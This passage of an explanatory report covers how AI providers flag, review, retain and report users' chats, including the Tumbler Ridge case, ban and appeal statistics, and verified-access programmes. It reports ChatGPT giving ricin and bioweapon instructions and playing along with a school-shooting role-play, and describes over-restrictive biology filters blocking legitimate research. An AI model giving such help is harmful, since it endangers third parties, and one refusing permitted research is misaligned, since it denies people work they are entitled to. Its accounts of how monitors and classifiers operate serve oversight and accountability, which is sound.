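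Anthropic now describes all of Claude's fallbacks as transparent, but this doesn't cover the instructions that Anthropic may add to the system prompt after a flag. Users may be unable to tell directly from a reply that these instructions were added. A refusal under Astra's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts may also look like any other refusal.

### Why one refusal proves nothing about an account

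In a hypothetical test, a tester sends the same 100 harmless but borderline prompts from two accounts, one of which has previously been flagged. The provider has authorised both accounts for this work, since OpenAI's rules prohibit unsolicited safety testing. The unflagged account gets 12 refusals and the flagged one gets 24.

A single refusal in this test would be very weak evidence that an account was flagged, because the unflagged account also got 12 refusals. Even if flagged accounts were always refused on 24% of such prompts and unflagged accounts on 12%, one refusal would only double the odds. If one account in 100 is flagged, the probability that this account was flagged would rise from 1% to about 2%.

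The full set of results is more interesting. Across both accounts, the refusal rate is 18%. If the accounts really had the same underlying rate, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points:

√(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054

The observed difference is 12 points, which gives a z-score of 0.12 ÷ 0.054, or about 2.2. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). Many researchers would call that statistically significant.

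This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated, but both accounts received the same prompts. A better test counts only the prompts on which the accounts differ. If the flagged account refused the 12 prompts that the other account refused and 12 more, the p-value falls to about 0.0005. If the two accounts refused entirely different prompts, it rises to about 0.07. The totals of 12 and 24 are therefore not enough to calculate the p-value, and a tester should publish the result for each prompt.

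A gap is also more likely to appear by chance when many people run the same test. If 20 people each compared a pair of identical accounts, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of them found a gap with a p-value of 0.03 or less. Anyone who found such a gap would be the most likely to post about it.

Even if the gap is real, the old flag may have nothing to do with it. There are several other explanations:

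- The accounts may be on different plans. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna, while paying subscribers on Plus and Pro get GPT-6 Sol until they reach their message limit and then drop to Luna. A Plus account could change models halfway through the 100 prompts.
- The tester may have used the accounts on different days. OpenAI updated Luna on October 29, and its average answer on a set of health questions became about 12% shorter. The update had nothing to do with any user's conduct.
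- One account may have its verified access switched on and the other may not. In its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI doesn't reduce refusals on approval alone. The user must also enable the access for each request through the workspace or project settings, and in Codex there is a separate switch.
- The model may have read different material, such as a saved memory or an earlier message.
- A router may have chosen a different model because of the subject. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. Whether this happened could depend on which model the user had selected.
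- The test itself may have changed the accounts. A hundred borderline prompts in an afternoon look much like the high volume of risky requests that could trigger OpenAI's account-wide checks. If one account reached the threshold after 40 prompts and the other after 90, the totals would differ even if both had started with a clean record.

The tester can deal with most of these problems by using fresh chats without memory, matching the accounts' plans and settings, and alternating between the accounts. The last problem, that the testing itself may affect an account, is harder to deal with. If the prompts are in random order, the tester can compare the refusal rates for the first 50 and the last 50. A higher rate in the last 50 would suggest that the testing is affecting the account.

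### Tests run through chat accounts

The same problems affect published tests of AI models, including many that have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A researcher who types questions into a chat product tests the model together with its classifiers, its fallbacks and whatever the provider has recorded about the account. This may suit a study of what customers get, but it is a poor way to find out what the model itself can do.

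Anthropic's own results show how much fallbacks can affect a benchmark score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, scored 84.3%, and 20.9% of its attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. If the other attempts went as they would have with Mythos 5, the interrupted ones scored about 18 percentage points lower on average than they would have with Mythos 5. Some of the gap may be chance, since Anthropic ran only 445 attempts for Mythos 5. A reader who saw only the 84.3% could easily miss that it combines the work of two models.

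Anthropic published the fallback rate beside the score. It didn't report a separate Fable result on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its finished form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work. An outside tester might have published a very low score and concluded that Fable was bad at programming.

A test through a chat account should therefore record which model wrote each answer, and count blocks, refusals and fallbacks separately. Even with direct access to the API, it is easy to attribute answers to the wrong model. After one fallback, later questions in the same conversation can go straight to Opus with no marker in the reply, and software that logs only the requested model will record Opus's answers as Fable's. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record for every reply.

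Counting refusals would not have detected the hidden limits on Fable 5, because the model kept answering, only less well. To detect such limits, a tester has to grade the answers and compare them with answers from a version known to be unrestricted, which outsiders rarely have.

A test with two accounts also has a more basic limitation, which is that it includes only one flagged account and one unflagged account. Even with 100 prompts, it can show that these two accounts differ but not that flagged accounts in general get more refusals. To support the general claim, the tester needs several accounts of each kind. If every flagged account got more refusals than every unflagged one, and the tester compared the accounts by rank, the p-value would be 0.10 with three accounts of each kind and about 0.03 with four.

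## When do people read flagged conversations?

People read only some flagged conversations. Automated systems deal with the rest, usually by blocking an answer or sending a warning. People are most likely to read chats that suggest serious harm, and providers report a small number of these to the police.

A large provider could hardly have people read every flagged message. The detector in the earlier example flagged 1,081 messages per million. On a service with a billion messages a day, that would be about 1.08 million flags. If each took two minutes to read, the provider would need about 4,500 people reading for eight hours every day, and 93% of the messages they read would be innocent.

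### From flag to reader at OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess an account or conversation in context after a flag. Read literally, this covers every flag, but OpenAI's other documents describe a smaller role for people. Its help page on problematic content describes automated tools that warn users or block replies, and mentions human experts only for reports from other people, such as someone sent a link to a shared chat. When its 2025 biology monitors blocked an answer, OpenAI started a human review only "when needed". According to the GPT-5.6 card, too, a person looks at an account only in certain cases. The April statement is mostly about violence, so it probably covers only flags that reach a reviewer.

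Those reviewers can read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and can consider relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. For example, a novelist might ask how long a stab wound takes to kill. The question might look alarming alone, but a reviewer who can see thirty pages of a detective story above it should easily recognise that it is for the story. The novelist may still dislike having a stranger read the draft.

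The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, conclude that the user may commit an act of violence, or refer the case for a more detailed human review. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work within secure systems and follow confidentiality rules. OpenAI doesn't specify in the statement whether reviewers see the user's name or how far back they can read.

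A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation because they show signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, even those for violence.

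OpenAI hasn't published the share of flags that people review, how quickly they review them or how often they get it wrong. Speed matters because the test for calling the police is whether harm is imminent. An error rate would be harder to produce, because nobody usually learns what a dismissed user went on to do. But OpenAI could have a second reviewer reread a random sample of dismissed cases and publish how often the two reviewers disagreed.

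People also read chats that no system has flagged. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies to improve its models. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

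### The rules at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Under Anthropic's 2025 privacy rules, staff could not read conversations on consumer accounts by default. They could read a chat if the user agreed to share it, for example by sending feedback. Otherwise, only designated members of the safety team could read conversations, and only when they needed to do so to enforce the usage policy.

Google's 2025 rules for the Gemini API let authorised employees assess prompts and answers that its abuse monitoring had flagged. Google also had human reviewers read some chats from the consumer Gemini app to improve its products, after disconnecting those chats from the user's account. This product review is closer to Project Lily than to a misuse investigation.

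Microsoft gave the most detail about who could read flagged conversations. In 2025, its Azure service used automated review first, including review by language models, and let staff read flagged prompts and answers if that wasn't enough. Each reader needed a manager's approval. If a customer had deployed the model in the European Economic Area, the reader had to be there too.

A business's end users have little control under any of these rules. A student who types into a language-learning app built on Azure may not know that Microsoft is involved or that one of its employees could read the message.

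### Summaries instead of transcripts

A provider can learn a lot about misuse without anyone reading individual chats. Anthropic's best-known tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain, Handa et al., 2024). Claude extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details. The system then groups conversations with similar summaries. Claude gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

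An analyst might see a group called "help with debugging Python scripts" and its approximate size, but not the scripts or the names of the people who wrote them. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, because describing a very small group could identify someone. Claude also checks the descriptions for private information before staff see them. In a test on synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy.

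Clio's minimum group size also hides some of the people a safety team most wants to find. If the minimum were 50 accounts (an invented figure), a spam operation with 80 accounts would show up, but one person planning an attack would not. Clio is therefore good at finding coordinated abuse but a poor substitute for reviewing individual threats.

Clio can also expose mistakes in other detectors. Anthropic compared Clio's results with those of its existing classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged some job seekers' résumés and some conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players fight monsters. An analyst who sees a large group of flagged chats about the game can fix the classifier without reading the individual conversations.

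Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it for enforcement. A small number of authorised staff could then trace a suspicious group of conversations back to individual accounts, although in 2024 Anthropic did not let Clio penalise accounts automatically. The cyber monitoring described earlier also has to keep the link to the account. In both cases, staff read less at first because they start with a summary, but the summary can still lead them to a particular person.

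### How long the text survives

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history at once, but the provider may keep a copy for weeks or years. These were the companies' standard periods in 2025, and they may have changed since:

| Service | Ordinary copies | Flagged or reviewed copies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Deleted and temporary chats: up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons |
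| Claude, individual plans | Deleted chats: up to 30 days | Text of flagged chats: up to 2 years. Classifier scores: up to 7 years |
| Gemini app | Temporary chats: up to 72 hours | Chats read by human reviewers: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Gemini API | Abuse-monitoring copies: 55 days | No separate standard period |
| Azure OpenAI | No general store of prompts for abuse review | Samples selected for abuse review: up to 30 days |

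If a student pastes a jailbreak prompt into a temporary ChatGPT chat and then closes it, the classifiers have already checked the prompt, and OpenAI may still store the text for 30 days. Closing the chat keeps it out of the student's history but doesn't undo a flag.

Anthropic's longer retention periods make sense for detecting slow or repeated misuse, since a reviewer can compare this month's attempt with one from last year. But they are also harder on innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags a conversation about a relative's overdose, Anthropic may keep it far longer than an ordinary deleted chat.

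Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. This normally leaves nothing for a person to read later, but in 2025 OpenAI still kept images for manual review if its scanners had flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers. The usage policy and the checks that run while the model is answering also still apply to these customers, so OpenAI can still block a request.

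Microsoft let approved Azure customers switch off both the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring and the human review that depends on it.

### Bans over biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal published an investigation on July 25, 2026 into what OpenAI did about users who had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal found that hundreds of people had done so since the summer of 2025. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

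OpenAI suspended the accounts and didn't tell the authorities. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, describes a user who asked how to make the poison ricin, received detailed instructions and mentioned killing their parents. Another wanted to alter the measles virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. People familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell whether users were trying to make weapons or only testing what the chatbots would do.

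Through detection and review, OpenAI found the accounts and closed them, but in some cases only after the model had given the help. In those cases, the ban could only prevent further help. OpenAI's biology monitors were already running by the summer of 2025, and they evidently missed some of the most serious requests.

OpenAI said in June 2025 that it "may notify relevant law enforcement" in egregious cases of biological misuse, but didn't commit to doing so. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report such requests, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains, so each company decides when a suspension is enough.

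OpenAI told the Journal that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. This test suits a threat to shoot somebody tomorrow better than it suits a biological threat. A person who wants to make a pathogen may need months of work and may never name a victim, so the risk could be credible long before it is imminent. The ricin case seems closer to the threshold because the user mentioned particular people, though a reviewer who had the whole conversation might have had good reason to think it was a joke or a test.

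OpenAI has since strengthened the safeguards that act before a ban, with the two-step scan in GPT-5.6 and the stronger trained refusals in Astra. These changes make a user less likely to get a dangerous answer, but it is still an open question whether OpenAI should tell anyone about a user who asked for one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence over several days. It passed the account to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some took the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company to report them. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and banned the account.

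On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Standard reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police with information about her after the attack.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system to catch returning banned users, but it found this account only after the police had named the attacker publicly.

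In this case the flag did reach people, and they took it seriously. If their decision was wrong, the fault was in the rule for what to do next. The ban also had a drawback, because once OpenAI had closed the account it could no longer see what the user wrote there, and it didn't know about the user's other account.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. Reviewers could find a risk of imminent violence without the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today. She dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", but the letter doesn't give the exact date of the change. If the looser rule was in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, and might have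 found this one in time.

In March, Minister Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess all the messages it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer them to the Canadian police, Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. In April, Solomon said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

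Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge that month for not alerting the police. OpenAI published its account of human review four days later. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the account for not mentioning the town.

Victims' families then filed seven lawsuits. In September the province of British Columbia also sued, alleging that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan the shooting. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that the province wants OpenAI to release the chat logs and pay to rebuild the school. The logs would help outsiders judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable, which is very hard to do from a summary written after the attack.

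### How many cases go to the police?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, which can serve as a rough baseline. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would make at least 800 referrals a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

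Even so, referrals are rare. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so 200 referrals in three months is about one for every 4.5 million users.

These referrals are separate from the requests that governments send to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse reports. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, whereas referrals over violence are mostly at OpenAI's discretion.

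### Should companies report sooner?

Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's staff disagreed about when to refer users to the police. In the summer of 2025, employees from several departments met to review about ten cases and agree on criteria for referrals, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises the Journal's May report. The investigators wanted to notify the police much more often. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, and the company worried that unannounced police visits would distress young people and their families.

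One of the cases involved a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting up his school for hours at a time. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun, and ChatGPT played along. OpenAI didn't report him, and employees know of no violence he has committed since. It did contact the police about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. A decision can be reasonable on the evidence and still turn out terribly, so Tumbler Ridge doesn't prove that every violent fantasy should be reported to the police. Nor does the outcome in Texas prove that OpenAI was right to stay silent there.

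One argument for reporting sooner is that a provider can do little alone. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't visit the user, talk to their family or find out whether they own a gun. The police can, and they may already know something that makes an ambiguous chat much more worrying. If the company waits until the chat alone shows a credible and imminent plan, it may wait for evidence that the user never types.

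A referral can also lead to court restrictions without a long prison sentence. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

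CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that laws restricting who may use chatbots would leave open what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. A clear duty would take the decision away from executives who have commercial reasons to avoid frightening their customers.

Geist (2026) disagrees in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, arguing that lower thresholds would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. People could face police investigations, or worse, over things they wrote in private. Geist also doubts that the rule would be limited to chatbots, since a duty to report suspicious writing would presumably also cover the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies handle.

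Fear of being reported to the police might also change what people type. Somebody with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and ChatGPT may persuade them to get help. If they expect to be reported, they may tell no one. Nobody seems to know how often either happens, which matters a lot to this argument.

Much depends on how many innocent people a lower threshold would catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 200 accounts to the police, including 8 of the 20, while a looser rule refers 2,000, including 16. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop eight more attackers, but it also sends them to 1,792 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 224 for each additional attacker.

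Many people would accept that trade if the police respond with a phone call or a quiet visit, but 1,792 unnecessary visits by armed officers could get somebody killed. The right threshold for a company therefore depends partly on how the local police behave, which is one reason to be sceptical of a single worldwide rule. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and criteria that take account of the Canadian context.

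Companies also have options between doing nothing and calling the police. Canada's discussions with OpenAI reportedly covered a protocol under which Canadian experts could assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. This would add outside judgement, but more strangers would read the chat. OpenAI can notify the parents of teenagers with linked accounts about violations involving violent threats. It may also temporarily suspend an account if ChatGPT repeatedly ends conversations in which the user seems fixated on violence.

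Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to the police each year. Governments could then set uniform requirements if the standards proved too strict. Disclosure seems right as a first step, because neither side can show how many dangerous people a given threshold misses or how many harmless people it catches. But disclosure alone would not help with the next ambiguous case, and a government that waited for several years of data would be accepting the companies' thresholds in the meantime.

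OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A total number of referrals would be of limited use, since it could rise whether OpenAI had become better at spotting danger or just more nervous. It would be much more useful to know how many referrals the police considered credible, and how many people who went on to commit violence had an account that OpenAI had flagged but decided not to report.

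## How often are the wrong people penalised, and what can they do?

Providers sometimes ban innocent people, and the public figures don't show how often. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which reports every six months the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it overturned. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

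| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

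The share of bans in early 2026 that were mistakes could be far lower than the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and people who think they are innocent are presumably much more likely to appeal. But the number of mistaken bans could also be higher than the 42,000 that were reversed, because many wrongly banned people never appeal and reviewers may reject some who do.

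Anthropic could publish the same figures for bans, appeals and reversals at very different error rates. At the 2026 rates, 1,000 bans would lead to about 35 appeals and four reversals. If only four of the 1,000 users were innocent, and all four appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.4%. If 50 were innocent, 20 of them appealed along with 15 guilty users, and reviewers restored only four of those 20 accounts, the error rate would be 5%.

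The number of reversals isn't an exact count of mistakes either. Anthropic might give someone who broke the rules a second chance, one person might appeal several times, and an appeal might concern a ban from the previous half-year.

Failed appeals don't show that Anthropic is willing to ban innocent people, because spammers can appeal too, and a reviewer who made no mistakes would reject all of their appeals. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the failed appeals as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one guilty one.

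Anthropic could estimate its error rate fairly cheaply by having reviewers recheck a random sample of 1,000 banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If 20 of the bans were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point. At 2%, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 228,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as it restored.

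### Why did bans rise so much in 2026?

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and gave no reason. The total isn't a count of jailbreakers, because the two most recent editions of the hub list breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as grounds for enforcement. A person banned for opening an account from an unsupported country could therefore count the same as one banned for repeatedly trying to get help with a weapon.

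The broader wording first appeared with the figure of 1.45 million, one report before the jump, so the jump probably didn't happen because Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban. The two earlier editions mention only the usage policy.

Anthropic's growth probably explains part of the rise in bans. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Bans in the first half of 2026 were 16.5 times those in the first half of 2025. The number of accounts may have grown much more slowly than revenue, because revenue also grows when existing customers spend more.

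Resellers and users in unsupported countries could account for a lot of the rest. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* puts this at $1.66–2.33 billion over nine months and gives unauthorised resale and use in countries such as Russia as examples. A reseller may open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one, so a fairly small number of people could generate many bans. However, Anthropic's tighter checks in August and September and the mass blocking of Russian accounts in October can't explain the total, which ends in June.

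Copying by rival companies seems to involve too few accounts to matter much here. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic identified over 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese companies used to train their own models, or about 0.2% of 11.4 million.

The number of appeals per 100 bans hardly changed (3.6, then 3.5), though it would probably have fallen sharply if most of the extra bans had hit throwaway accounts. The share of successful appeals also tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or restored one large batch of accounts it had banned in error. A breakdown of bans by reason would help to explain these figures.

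OpenAI's figures allow little comparison. Its transparency page lists government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. Its spreadsheets on moderation in the EU are easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so a total of the "suspensions" would include people who never lost access. OpenAI may also count several actions for one piece of content.

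Online platforms reversed about four in ten of the decisions that users challenged in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA appeals*. Anthropic reversed about one in thirty in the same period. The comparison is very loose, partly because the platforms' figures include decisions about single posts, which are probably easier to get wrong and easier to reverse than account bans.

### Confirmed mistakes and users' complaints

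The best-documented mistake is one that OpenAI admitted. On June 5, 2026, the company announced that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) has a copy of the status updates. OpenAI first marked the incident as resolved that afternoon, found more affected users in the evening, and closed it the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began. It restored the accounts and emailed their owners, but the updates don't give the number of people affected or the cause. (Later that month, OpenAI's fraud and abuse systems also wrongly limited some Codex accounts, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026).)

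In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claims that appealing promptly made things worse. Madbaron says an automatic rejection came within hours, before OpenAI restored the accounts of everyone who had waited instead of appealing. Support then wrote that it could not override a final decision. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. The employee dated the mass suspension to July 5, a month after the date in the status log.

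An outsider can't tell which of them is right about the ban. But a rule that stops support from reopening a final decision is bad if the company can later discover a fault in its own system. OpenAI would do better to recheck every appeal it rejected shortly before or during such a fault.

In most other cases, the only evidence is what the user says happened. In January 2026 Hugo Daniel, a developer who paid €220 a month for Claude, lost access while using one copy of Claude to write an instruction file for another. When the second copy made mistakes, Daniel pasted them into the first, which revised the file and began writing some of the instructions in capital letters. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, Daniel suspects that these instructions looked like prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read.

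The theory is plausible, since the classifiers check files as well as messages, but Daniel calls it "just a guess", and Anthropic never gave a reason. ypyl's *Anthropic Bans User for Automating Claude Instructions* nevertheless reports as fact that the capital letters set off Anthropic's defences and that the system flagged a possible jailbreak.

Organisation-wide bans can affect people who have done nothing unusual. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by a user called alpinisme, describes how about 70 employees of an agricultural technology company received suspension emails one Monday. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so alpinisme first searched their own recent chats for a cause. They wondered whether the company's conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban, but had no evidence. Anthropic hadn't replied a day and a half later.

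The company's separate API account still worked, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it. But the administrators could no longer log in to see what they were being charged for, because they used the same email addresses for both accounts.

According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, recent evidence suggests that when Anthropic suspends a customer, the suspension may affect user access, administrators' control, appeals and billing differently.

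Location is another common source of complaints. In *None-US Claude users*, a user called Amir6 reports receiving three emails at once on June 17, 2026, saying that "suspicious signals" suggested a possible breach of the supported-country policy. Amir6 had been a customer for over two years and mostly used Claude for business planning and research. If this report is accurate, the ban had nothing to do with jailbreaking but affected Amir6's work much as a jailbreaking ban would have.

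ChatGPT users made similar complaints in November 2026. iXBT's *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов* (2026) describes a subscriber on the $200 plan whose account was deactivated without warning. The subscriber suspected the cause was connecting through VPN servers in several countries. A VPN routes a person's internet traffic through another computer, which can make them appear to be elsewhere. Another user said OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier.

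The company that protects ChatGPT's website may block a VPN's address. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026) points out that this is different from losing the account, and that OpenAI hasn't confirmed that VPNs caused these bans or that the cases are connected.

Complaints like these can't show how common mistakes are. People who broke the rules may tell the same story as people who didn't, and someone who loses an account they hardly used has little reason to post about it. The complaints do show that banned users often have to guess the reason, which makes it hard to write a good appeal.

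### Appealing a ban

A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member in good standing can request a review on the screen that lists the organisation. Someone who has only been warned can dispute the warning by email. Anthropic has said that its replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and the amount of email it receives.

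OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service. It may reassess a case based on new information, and it reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. A reviewer can't see everything about a user's work, so evidence from outside the chat is probably the most useful thing to send. A security tester, for example, could include the contract in which a client authorised the test.

Sending the same appeal repeatedly can be risky. OpenAI warns that it may take action against people who misuse its complaints process, for instance by submitting clearly unfounded notices. Social media companies already impose suspensions for unfounded complaints. Maynard counts about 1.65 million in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them at YouTube.

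It isn't clear how often a person reads an appeal. In its transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. OpenAI also said that the violations behind a closure typically came from manual review and that a human agent reviewed appeals. One of the ChatGPT users who complained in November 2026 reported two rejections, one after a few minutes and the other after about one minute. If those times are right, probably nobody read the case carefully. OpenAI may have changed its process since 2024, or a reviewer may have rejected an obvious case at a glance.

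Besides a successful appeal, banned users may need their data or a refund. Claude users on individual plans can usually still export their data, while some banned ChatGPT users report losing their conversation history, notes and saved memories. Daniel and Amir6 got refunds without any admission that their bans were wrong, but nextfav, in *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, reports getting no refund for a business subscription. Anyone who relies on a chatbot for work has good reason to keep copies of their data elsewhere, and a company has good reason to give its billing administrator a separate login.

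### Who can get verified access?

Verified-access programmes can prevent some wrongful flags, because a provider that knows who a user is can allow more requests before becoming suspicious. OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledges that restrictions on dual-use requests have created friction for people acting in good faith.

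Individuals could join by verifying their identity online, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed still more capable or permissive models had to apply to an invitation-only programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers for defensive work, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users. Verified members still have to follow the usage policy, so they can be banned for attacking systems without permission.

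Biologists seem to have a harder time. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several researchers complain that they can't apply with a personal account. A virologist in Taiwan says their university has no institutional account and no budget for one. An immunology student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal subscription, says half of their work is now off limits even though OpenAI has already checked their ID. All of this comes from users, and OpenAI may have routes into the programme that they didn't find.

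The virologist, for example, asked whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates in it, and OpenAI blocked the answer. The virologist blames a crude filter that reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". OpenAI's system is more sophisticated than a list of words, but a model that assesses the whole question can still be far too restrictive.

A reasonable argument for requiring institutional affiliation is that a passport proves who somebody is, but not that they have a laboratory with safety rules and colleagues who would notice something odd. The case for individual access is stronger in cybersecurity, because many competent people work alone and need only a computer.

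An institution could vouch for a researcher without buying a subscription. The virologist suggests that OpenAI accept an institutional email address or staff ID, and the student proposes a yearly check of transcripts, grants and publications. Either would let in many researchers who can't currently join the programme for financial or administrative reasons. OpenAI would have to spend more time on each application. Some fraudsters would forge the documents, so approval could at first cover ordinary dual-use questions but not the most dangerous ones.

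Hobbyists would still be left out, since they have no employer or publications to show.

### Legal rights in the European Union

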